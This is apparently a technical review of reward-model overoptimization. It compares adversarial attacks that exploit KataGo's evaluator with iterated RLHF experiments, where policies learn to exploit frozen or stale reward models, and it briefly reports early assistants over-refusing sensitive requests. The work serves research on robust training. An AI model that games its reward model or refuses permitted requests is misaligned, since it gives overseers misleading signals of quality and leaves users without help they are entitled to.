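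During AlphaGo's reinforcement learning, the current policy network played against randomly selected earlier versions of itself. According to Silver and colleagues, this stabilized training by preventing overfitting to the current policy. An older version may still exploit a weakness that the latest version no longer exploits. This reasoning explains the design but does not establish how much the extra opponents contributed.

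The Atari experiments suggest that correction does not require an opponent that learns. The active agents played fixed games and learned well from their own data, while the passive agents failed. A game that takes away points or ends the attempt can penalize a bad action as reliably as a rival player. In Go, the opponent does much of the penalizing, because a bad move often does no harm until someone exploits it. In ordinary RLHF, the rater does it, and has to notice the flaw without help from anyone who gains by exposing it.

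### Freezing a game's value network

None of these experiments freezes a game's value network while the policy keeps training, which would be the closest match to a frozen reward model. With the copied Atari agents, the policy that produced the data instead stayed fixed while the evaluator kept learning.

AlphaGo's developers trained its value network last, on games from a policy that had finished learning. The search then looked for moves that this fixed network rated highly, and AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A frozen value network can therefore withstand a lot of search. But half of each evaluation came from rollouts that ended in real scores, and no policy trained against the network for millions of games. AlphaGo's persistent delusions also show that a strong program can have serious errors in its evaluator.

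A direct test could start with a partly trained AlphaZero on a 9×9 board, which would keep the cost manageable. The policy and the value head would need separate networks, because in AlphaZero they share weights, and training one would change the other. Researchers could then continue training in three ways:

- The control run updates both networks as usual.
- The frozen run updates the policy but leaves the value network unchanged.
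- The old-data run updates both networks, but the value network learns only from new games played by the original, partly trained version.

At regular intervals, the researchers would compare the value network's forecasts with the results of games played from positions the current policy had chosen. They would also test each policy against the same group of outside opponents. If fresh results correct most of the errors, the frozen run's forecasts should come to overestimate the chances of the player who chose the position, and its progress should stall. If search is enough, the frozen run should stay close to the control. If the value network needs results from the current policy, the old-data run should also develop errors, even though its labels are true and its training continues.

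Even the frozen run would be safer than RLHF with a frozen reward model, because the search would still score finished games by the rules. A closer analogue of RLHF would stop every game after, say, 30 moves and use the frozen network's evaluation as the result. The policy would then train to reach positions that the network rates as won, and no game would run long enough for its real result to contradict that rating.

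## Whether game evaluators are robust or were never attacked in training

If a game program seldom profits from its evaluator's errors, the evaluator may be accurate, or it may have serious errors that self-play never exposes because both sides share them. One way to find out is to train a second program solely to beat the first.

### An opponent trained against a fixed KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, from search and the results of its own games. The researchers froze a copy of it, the victim, and trained a new network, the adversary, from random weights by having it play against that copy. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to the weights, and its search used the victim's policy network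 to predict the victim's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the finished KataGo, so it first played an early version that did no search, then stronger versions as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

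A repeat of the attack, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, revealed a second weakness. At 4,096 visits (simulated lines of play) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly. It ranked around 17 kyu on a public server, a novice level, and lost to a novice on the research team. Since it still defeats a program that beats professionals, it must be exploiting a specific weakness in that program.

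Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these two programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

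### Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save its stones with moves that a human beginner might find, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

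David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation that he considers likely, though he is unsure of the details. KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so it can estimate a group's liberties by adding up counts that travel along the connected stones. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of a stone or two, which left the state of the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which fits Wu's explanation.

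Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so self-play produced few results that could correct the error. Even when a ring did appear, the result would show that it was vulnerable only if the opponent attacked it, and the opponent used the same network that rated the ring as safe.

The passing attack shows how wrong an evaluator can be in unfamiliar games. In 250 games against KataGo without search, the value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. Its predictions of the final score were typically off by about 223 points. The adversary's value head, which had trained on games of this kind, was typically off by less than 2 points. A network can therefore learn to judge these positions by training on their results.

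### How closely this matches a frozen reward model

Like a language model in RLHF, the adversary trains for a long time against a frozen network, in this case KataGo, and finds inputs that the network badly misjudges. The density-ratio argument predicts this, since positions that were rare in KataGo's training became common in the adversary's games.

However, the adversary has to defeat the whole agent. A position that KataGo's value head overrates helps the adversary only if KataGo's policy and search also lead into it and then fail to find a way out. A reward model lacks this protection because its score for a single response is final.

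The rewards also differ. The adversary is rewarded for the true result of the game, not the frozen network's score, so a higher reward means it is winning more. A closer counterpart in language would be a model rewarded by a perfect judge for finding responses that the reward model overrates. The Go experiments therefore show that an attacker can find serious errors, but they do not measure how often ordinary training would drift towards them.

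Search gave KataGo partial protection. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But an adversary trained against deeper searches set longer traps. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary facing less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. This is consistent with KataGo misjudging related positions in the same way, an error that more search does not average away.

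### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 network playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, with the ring now at the centre of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

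Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair. They beat the December 2023 network with another ring attack and found a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It then needed to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating a board position prevented the capture. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng's group then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

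They also tested two defences of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence, starting with the May 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues.

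| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the sequence | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
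| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Each share includes the training of the earlier adversary from which the attack started. The transformer's share is high mainly because the transformer itself had little training. The extra training for that attack used about three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer did.

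The repairs probably made KataGo harder to attack, since the original adversary had won 97% at the same number of visits. The rise from 47% to 75% against successive KataGo networks does not mean that the repairs made KataGo weaker, because the attackers' training also differed. More search helped too, as the separately trained adversary that won 81% against the nine-round victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

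### Nine rounds against a moving exploiter

The nine-round experiment measured what happens when a system is repeatedly retrained while an exploiter adapts to it. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The victim trained until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new victim until it won most games or used up its compute budget.

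Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It generally beat all the earlier adversaries too, since its training data still included games from previous rounds, so the failures did not come from forgetting old defences. The last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

All the adversaries in the sequence attacked rings, but the size, location and contents of the ring varied. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The victims learned to handle the versions they had met but did not reliably handle the next one. A refitted reward model for language had shown a similar mixture of old and new exploits, but errors in its preference data could have contributed. In Go, every training game ended with a correct result, so mislabelled results cannot explain why the exploits kept returning.

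Finding the attacks used 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Nine rounds were too few to rule this out. The defensive training may also have weakened ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used equal search.

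Because the transformer was also defeated, convolutional networks are probably not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that always faces an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may explore too little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers lowered the original adversary's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9% in tests based on 24 games. But the network had learned from human games instead of self-play, and the adversary did not train against it. KataGo began moving its self-play training to transformers in August 2026, but given Tseng and colleagues' evidence, that change alone is unlikely to fix the weakness.

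Another option is to change self-play itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim for a strategy no opponent can exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used R-NaD, a method of the second kind, to train an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers then trained exploiters against frozen copies of the agent in a small three-player version of the game. More self-play reduced the exploiters' profit from about 1 unit per round against an early copy to about 0.25 against later ones.

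### Errors that remain in small games

Go is too large for anyone to compute perfect play, so these attacks reveal particular errors without showing how common errors are. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can calculate the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

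The researchers examined 60 self-play games in Connect Four and 60 on each of two rectangular Chomp boards. Every game contained at least one mistake, according to the solver. On square Chomp boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the program chose a correct move whenever it had a winning position in the games they checked.

The Connect Four solver prefers quick wins and slow losses, so some of the moves it rejected may not have changed the result. In Chomp, every rejected move gave up a winning position. The study used only three training runs per game and did not vary the amount of search, so larger programs might do better.

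Accurate game results sometimes reinforced the value head's errors. In Connect Four, the player to move was theoretically losing in 814 of the positions examined, but won from 117 of them because the opponent also made a mistake. Training on these results pushes the value head to rate lost positions as good.

Kong and colleagues also tested the programs on positions reached by random legal moves:

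| | Moves matching the solver in self-play | Moves matching the solver in random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 board | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 board | 47.4% | 40.0% |

The programs did worse in the random positions in all three cases, but each sample had only 34 to 56 positions, and the samples may have differed in difficulty.

Adding the solver's best moves to the training labels helped, but did not always remove this gap. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the improved program played all 60 of its own games perfectly but chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 random positions. On the 9×10 board, it did worse in its own games (94.8% correct) than in random positions (all 34 correct). Kong and colleagues suggest that the program on the larger board may be unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. As with KataGo's rings, a program's evaluator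 may still be badly wrong in positions that its training doesn't visit, even if the program does well in its own games.

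## How much repeated retraining reduces overoptimization

In Atari games, exploits lasted only when labelling stopped. When Baldo and colleagues refitted a language model's reward model once and froze it again, overoptimization returned. Some chatbot developers do something in between, refitting the reward model at intervals while they keep improving the policy. Experiments that repeat this several times can measure how much overoptimization it removes and how much remains.

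### One round of iterated RLHF

In each round of retraining, developers fit a reward model to the preferences collected so far, train the policy against it and collect new preferences on the policy's responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) names the Claude and Llama models as systems that use this method, citing reports from 2022 to 2024. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes most existing RLHF as offline, meaning that developers collect the preferences once, from fixed policies.

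*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) contrasts updating the policy after every comparison with training in rounds on very large batches, which suits language models because updating them takes a lot of resources. Developers use the terms "iterated" and "online" loosely. Anthropic, for example, called its weekly procedure "iterated online RLHF" although it trained a new model each time.

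Developers have three choices to make in every round:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preferences for fitting the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward for training the policy | The latest reward model's score; the mean or lowest score from all reward models so far; the score from one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised model from before RLHF; the previous round's policy; a blend of weights |

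Pooling comparisons from all rounds takes more compute with each round. With 1,000 new comparisons a round, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000, and the four models together process 10,000, compared with 4,000 if each trained only on its own round's data. Averaging the reward models' scores requires running every old model during policy training, while averaging their weights produces a single model to run.

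The blend works as follows. If w is the policy's weights at the start of a round and v its weights at the end, the next round starts from

w_next = (1 − η)w + ηv

With η = 0, every round starts from the supervised model. With η = 1, the policy simply carries on from where it stopped.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated Anthropic's reward models and policies about once a week. They attributed the overoptimization in their split-data experiment to having too few comparisons of high-scoring responses. To fix this, they had crowdworkers talk to the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed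 several versions at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the original data. But the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy used a reward model trained only on the original data. The other used a reward model trained on an even mixture of original data, comparisons of best-of-n responses, and comparisons of responses from the weekly RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

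The extra quality therefore came from replacing two-thirds of the original comparisons with comparisons of better responses, rather than from extra labels. Only half of those better responses came from policies trained by RLHF. The experiment measured the policies' quality but did not test whether it would have declined later.

Even with the new data, responses became harder to judge as they improved. The final reward model agreed with 74% of held-out choices in the original data, 70% in the best-of-n data and 67% in the data from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly policies also did not match the reward model's predictions.

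The question raters are asked matters as well as the timing. Earlier in the project, many policies began giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In the conversations about harmful requests, crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful response, so the reward model learned from their labels what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply looks like. Bai and colleagues doubted that more such labels would help, since a flat refusal already scored very well. They reduced the problem by training on more prompts about ordinary helpfulness, and planned to ask raters for the best response instead.

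*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar schedule. Meta collected a total of more than a million preference comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. It gathered preferences on the latest models before each new round of tuning because improving the policy changes the responses that the reward model has to judge, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the new ones.

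Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data, to check whether the policy was raising one score without the other. It found no sign of this and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. Meta did not compare against a version without updates, so this remains a hypothesis. In comparisons with ChatGPT, however, Meta's own reward models rated the chat model more favourably than GPT-4 did as a judge.

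One problem came from discarding old data too quickly. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each policy on the best responses from the preceding version alone. The model improved overall, but the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing poems that rhyme. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. The discarded data was the policy's, not the reward model's, but the question of how much old data to keep arises for both.

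### Four rounds with a simulated rater

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measures the effect of repeated retraining most directly. It extends the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues from one round to four. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then fitted a new proxy and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

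The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a hundredth of the small penalty that Coste and colleagues needed alongside an ensemble to prevent overoptimization. This is a severe test because the policies could move very far from the supervised model.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model each round kept positive gold scores even at high divergences, however the researchers combined the preferences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. For most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

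| Preferences for the fourth reward model | Number of comparisons | Gold score in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Far better than the first round |
| Sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

A reward model fitted only to the latest round prevented the collapse with no more labels than the first reward model had, so its advantage must come from which responses the labels covered. Pooling the labels from all four rounds did better than sampling from the same rounds, so the number of labels helped too. The latest-only result comes from four seeds instead of eight because computing time ran out.

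The study has no run with 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's responses, so it cannot show how pooled fresh labels compare with the same number of early ones. Bai and colleagues partly fill this gap with an equal-sized comparison, in which the fresher mixture did better.

The flattening may be partly because each round adds a smaller share of new data. The second round doubles the pooled data, while the fourth adds only a third. But the remaining errors are also in the places where labels are hardest to get. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their whole distributions, which can differ even when the averages match. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike as the policy approached the responses in the reward model's training data, then separated again as it moved past them.

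Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a performatively stable model. A reward model is stable in this sense if training a policy against it, collecting labels on the policy's responses, and refitting produces the same reward model. Repeated refitting provably converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different response the highest-scoring one.

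Two more studies found that repairs postpone the decline. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) replaced the reward model with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response. In medical and financial tasks, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined rapidly. When the researchers repeatedly refined the rubrics using varied and very good responses, quality stayed high for much longer, but overoptimization still appeared late in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired a reward for insulin dosing, but it failed under longer training. They advise training a new policy on a repaired reward for only as many steps as the repair process used.

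In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or weights of old reward models did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the lowest score worked substantially better and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Pooling was still the most dependable choice, and it needs only one reward model during policy training.

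### Where to restart the policy

Starting every round from the supervised model was the safest option. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the worst runs still did not recover.

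A better reward model should in theory lead a bad policy back to good behaviour. One obstacle is that long optimization leaves the policy with very little variety. If it now writes a sensible kind of response only once in 10,000 attempts, a round with 1,000 prompts and two responses per prompt has an 18% chance of including even one. The raters will mostly compare bad responses with each other, and the optimizer will rarely have a sensible one to reinforce. The KL penalty does not help, because in these runs it held the policy near its starting point for the round, which was already overoptimized.

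Restarting from the supervised model discards the policy's learned exploits but keeps the labels that exposed them. However, each new policy has to relearn the last one's improvements, and it can move only as far from the supervised model as one round of training takes it. Anthropic trained a new model every round, and Meta also returned to its base model for each version, so early practice matches the safest option in the experiment.

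McKinney and colleagues' finished reward models often failed when used to train new agents, but those agents started with random movements. A restarted language model's first responses are closer to the reward model's training data, because the pooled data includes first-round comparisons of the supervised model's own responses.

AlphaZero trains one network continuously and never resets it to an earlier version. This probably doesn't lead to overoptimization because exploration keeps the games varied and losses count against a bad habit even when the network has no better example to compare it with. Preference labels only compare responses, so they can't penalize a flaw that both responses share.

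### Updating after every 64 labels

A continuing policy can work in RLHF if the corrections come often enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It scored two responses to each prompt, used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the scores into a probability of preferring each response, and sampled its choice from those probabilities. Training used up to 200,000 prompts with one choice each, in batches of 64.

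The researchers compared four ways of spending these labels:

- Offline RLHF collected every label on the starting policy's responses, then fitted the reward model and trained the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collected new labels from the latest policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, then trained a new reward model on all the data and a new policy from the original starting point.
- Online RLHF adjusted the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64.
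- Uncertainty-guided RLHF did the same but chose which responses to compare, looking for pairs whose outcome it could not predict.

For the last method, the researchers added 100 small networks with different random starting weights to the reward model. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater saw the pair for which these networks' predictions differed most. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have taught the model almost nothing. The networks' predictions differed far more for the pair "positive" and "Neutral".

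All three methods that refreshed the labels did much better than offline RLHF. The uncertainty-guided version did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that this version with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well past the data.

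The tenfold saving comes from both frequent updates and a better choice of comparisons. The difference between the offline and periodic runs is better evidence for the effect of refreshing alone, because they used the same kind of reward model and the same update rules. Even that difference mainly measures how much improvement each label produces. Fresh labels raised the best result the policy could reach, but the measurement excludes any later decline in the offline run, because the offline method saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts.

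When the researchers updated the policy directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method, which kept one. A reward model can apply what it learns from one choice to many other responses. In the online method, the reward model ranked all 16 responses to a prompt, and the policy learned from the highest and lowest as well as from the pair the rater had seen.

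### The collapse of plain online training

In plain online training, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and developers could also go back to an earlier version of the policy, but both gave worse results than the eventual fix.

That fix changes one number in the update. For a response y compared with another response y′, the plain method uses the signal

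s = P(y preferred to y′) − ½

where the reward model supplies the probability. A positive signal makes y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters the update in both orders, so the two signals always cancel. If the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning, y gets +0.2 and y′ gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant ε to every signal and called it an "affirmative nudge". With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. When the reward model sees no difference between the responses, both now receive a slight push upwards instead of none.

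The researchers do not identify what caused the collapse. The constant is the same for good and bad responses, so it cannot correct a reward model that overrates particular ones. This points towards a fault in the policy update rather than reward hacking. One possibility is that lowering one response's probability raises that of others, including responses that nobody has sampled or judged, and that the damage builds up over many updates. The constant would reduce this effect. But it also affects what the policy writes next, and therefore the reward model's data, so reward hacking may still have played some part.

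With the nudge, the policy kept training without restarts, so it resembled AlphaZero much more than Wolf and colleagues' policies did. It also took two optimization steps for every 64 labels, whereas theirs took 6,000 for every 1,000 labels. Their continuing policies therefore had far more time to exploit each reward model before the next correction. The density-ratio argument predicts this difference, because a policy that changes only a little between refits stays close to responses that raters have judged. The studies also differ in model size, algorithm and penalty, so update frequency may not fully explain it.

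### Comparisons that cannot correct the error

Recent labels help only if they compare the right responses. Li and Yan prove this for a simple case with three possible responses, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. They analyse an existing online method that gives a bonus to responses whose quality is uncertain. If the method has not yet sampled A, its estimates of how B and C compare with A are uncertain, so the bonus makes it choose B and C more often. Because both responses in each comparison come from the same policy, the method mostly compares B with C, which gives no information about A.

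The mistake can last a long time. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best one for about 11,000 rounds, with one new comparison in each.

Comparing the policy with a fixed reference model has the opposite weakness. Suppose two responses are better than the reference by 5 and 7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would beat it 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, and raters would need hundreds of comparisons with the reference to tell which was better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan therefore propose comparing the current policy with the previous round's, and prove that the learning time then no longer grows exponentially. Their proof covers a fixed list of responses without prompts. Meta had already used a similar method, in which raters compared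 responses from two model variants, often including the previous version.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found a related problem in a language model. They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then put it through five rounds of RLHF with GPT-4.1 as the rater. The rater favored the better answers, not the word, but the reward model learned to reward both. In the first three rounds, the share of responses containing the word rose towards 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth and was largely under control in the fifth, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

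The correction came late because, once nearly every response contained "AI", the new comparisons usually had the word on both sides. Such comparisons could not add evidence in the word's favour, so they diluted the old evidence, but they supplied little evidence against it. A rater who had compared equally good answers with and without the word could have separated its effect from that of quality much sooner. The researchers planted this link, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise on their own.

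### When a refit strengthens the error

Retraining can even make overoptimization worse, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, but ordinary iterated RLHF ignores this and trains the policy as if the reward model would never change. The paper shows mathematically that a policy that took future refits into account would optimize a different reward, with an extra term for how each response shifts the reward model. That term penalizes responses that the reward model currently overrates, because labels on them will soon lower their score.

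A test of the idea used a simulated task with ten adjustable numbers and a single best setting. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples, all with exact labels, and five new samples arrived at each step. Ordinary training moved towards the best setting at first and then drifted away, while training with the extra term reached it and stayed there.

Every label was fresh and correct, so neither stale data nor bad raters can have caused the drift. The most likely cause is that the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward everywhere. Fitting it to the latest samples could therefore make its predictions worse elsewhere, and because it trained on only ten steps' worth of data, examples of its earlier mistakes soon dropped out. Ordinary training improved substantially when the researchers gave the reward model more capacity. DAgger's guarantee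 likewise requires a learner that can fit the old and new data together.

The exact correction requires knowing the true quality of each response, which would make a reward model unnecessary. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose an approximation based on how the reward model's scores change between refits. In its simplest form, it adds the latest change in a response's score to its current score. If a refit lowers one response from 0.9 to 0.7, its corrected score is 0.5, and training favors a response that stayed at 0.6.

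The researchers tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the simulated rater's true preferences beat ordinary iterated RLHF 63% of the time. The practical approximation beat it 55% of the time, with 374 of the 817 comparisons tied, so the approximation's benefit is small so far. The reward model was also unusually limited because the researchers trained only its final layer. A larger one trained without that restriction might need the correction less.

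### The same simulated rater as teacher and examiner

In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, a single model both supplied the labels and measured the results. This makes large experiments affordable, but it hides any gap between raters' approval and true quality, because the experiments define quality as the simulated rater's opinion.

The simulated rater is itself a neural network fitted to human preferences, with its own errors. Suppose it slightly overrates long answers. Each refit would make the proxy reproduce this bias more closely, the policy would write longer answers, and the gold score would rise. The same run might look like overoptimization if it were judged by human raters on an independent test. So even if retraining nearly closes the gap between proxy and gold scores, as reported, the gap between the gold score and what people would want on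 reflection could be growing.

Simulated raters also pay equal attention to every response. People may find highly optimized responses harder to judge than ordinary ones, as the readers and programmers in Wen and colleagues' study did. Their labels would then get worse just as the policy came to depend on them. Asghari and colleagues' rater made random choices between similar responses, but this randomness averages out as labels accumulate.

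Bai and colleagues had people both supply the labels and compare the finished models, so their results don't depend on a simulated rater. But these crowdworkers came from the same pool, so a mistake that most of them shared would still have counted as an improvement. Gauthier and colleagues used one model to supply the labels and another as the judge, though both were language models and may have shared some biases.

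An experiment combining these designs could expose shared mistakes of this kind. Raters would have three minutes per question to label the policy's responses over several rounds, as in iterated RLHF, and the researchers would already know the correct answers. Retraining would be correcting real errors if approval and correctness rose together, but if approval kept rising while correctness stalled, each new round would be training the policy to satisfy hurried raters.

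## Retraining on checkable outcomes instead of human choices

In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, so developers can retrain an evaluator on results instead of raters' choices. Training then looks much more like AlphaZero's. The policy makes attempts, a fixed rule scores them, and the scores correct the evaluator while the policy keeps learning.

When a rule can score answers, a model can be trained without a learned evaluator, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But the rule scores only the finished answer, which may come after thousands of tokens, and gives no credit for good steps in a failed attempt. Rules also reject some correct answers because of their format. A learned evaluator can help with both problems, provided the policy doesn't exploit it.

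### How PRIME turns right answers into token rewards

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that trains a process reward model alongside the policy. Labelling individual steps throughout training is too expensive, so the reward model learns only from whether whole answers are correct.

The reward model is itself a language model. It scores each token by comparing the probability it gives that token with the probability from a fixed reference model:

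r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

Here π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is the reference model, y_<t is the tokens so far, and β is 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the reward model gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.055.

The sum of the token rewards is the score of the whole response, r(y). Training minimizes

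ℓ = −[z log σ(r(y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programs, z is the share of tests passed. When an answer is correct, training raises its total score, which requires making some of its tokens more probable under π_φ. Tokens typical of correct answers therefore gain reward, and tokens typical of wrong answers lose it. The changes can be small. To signal a 90% chance of being correct, the total must reach log 9, or about 2.2. In a response of 500 tokens, the reward model can do this by making each token about 9% more likely than the reference model does.

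This form of reward comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement.

Each PRIME training step has six parts:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A rule compares each mathematical answer with the known one, or runs each program on a set of tests.
3. A filter drops the prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
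4. The reward model scores every token of the remaining responses.
5. The reward model trains on those responses and their results.
6. The policy trains on a combination of the token rewards and the checked results.

PRIME subtracts the average result of the other three responses to the same prompt from each response's checked result. If only one of the four is correct, that response receives 1 and the others receive −1/3. PRIME then gives each token the sum of the token rewards from that token to the end of the response, after subtracting a similar average. The policy therefore always receives the true result, and the token rewards adjust how much credit each part of the response gets.

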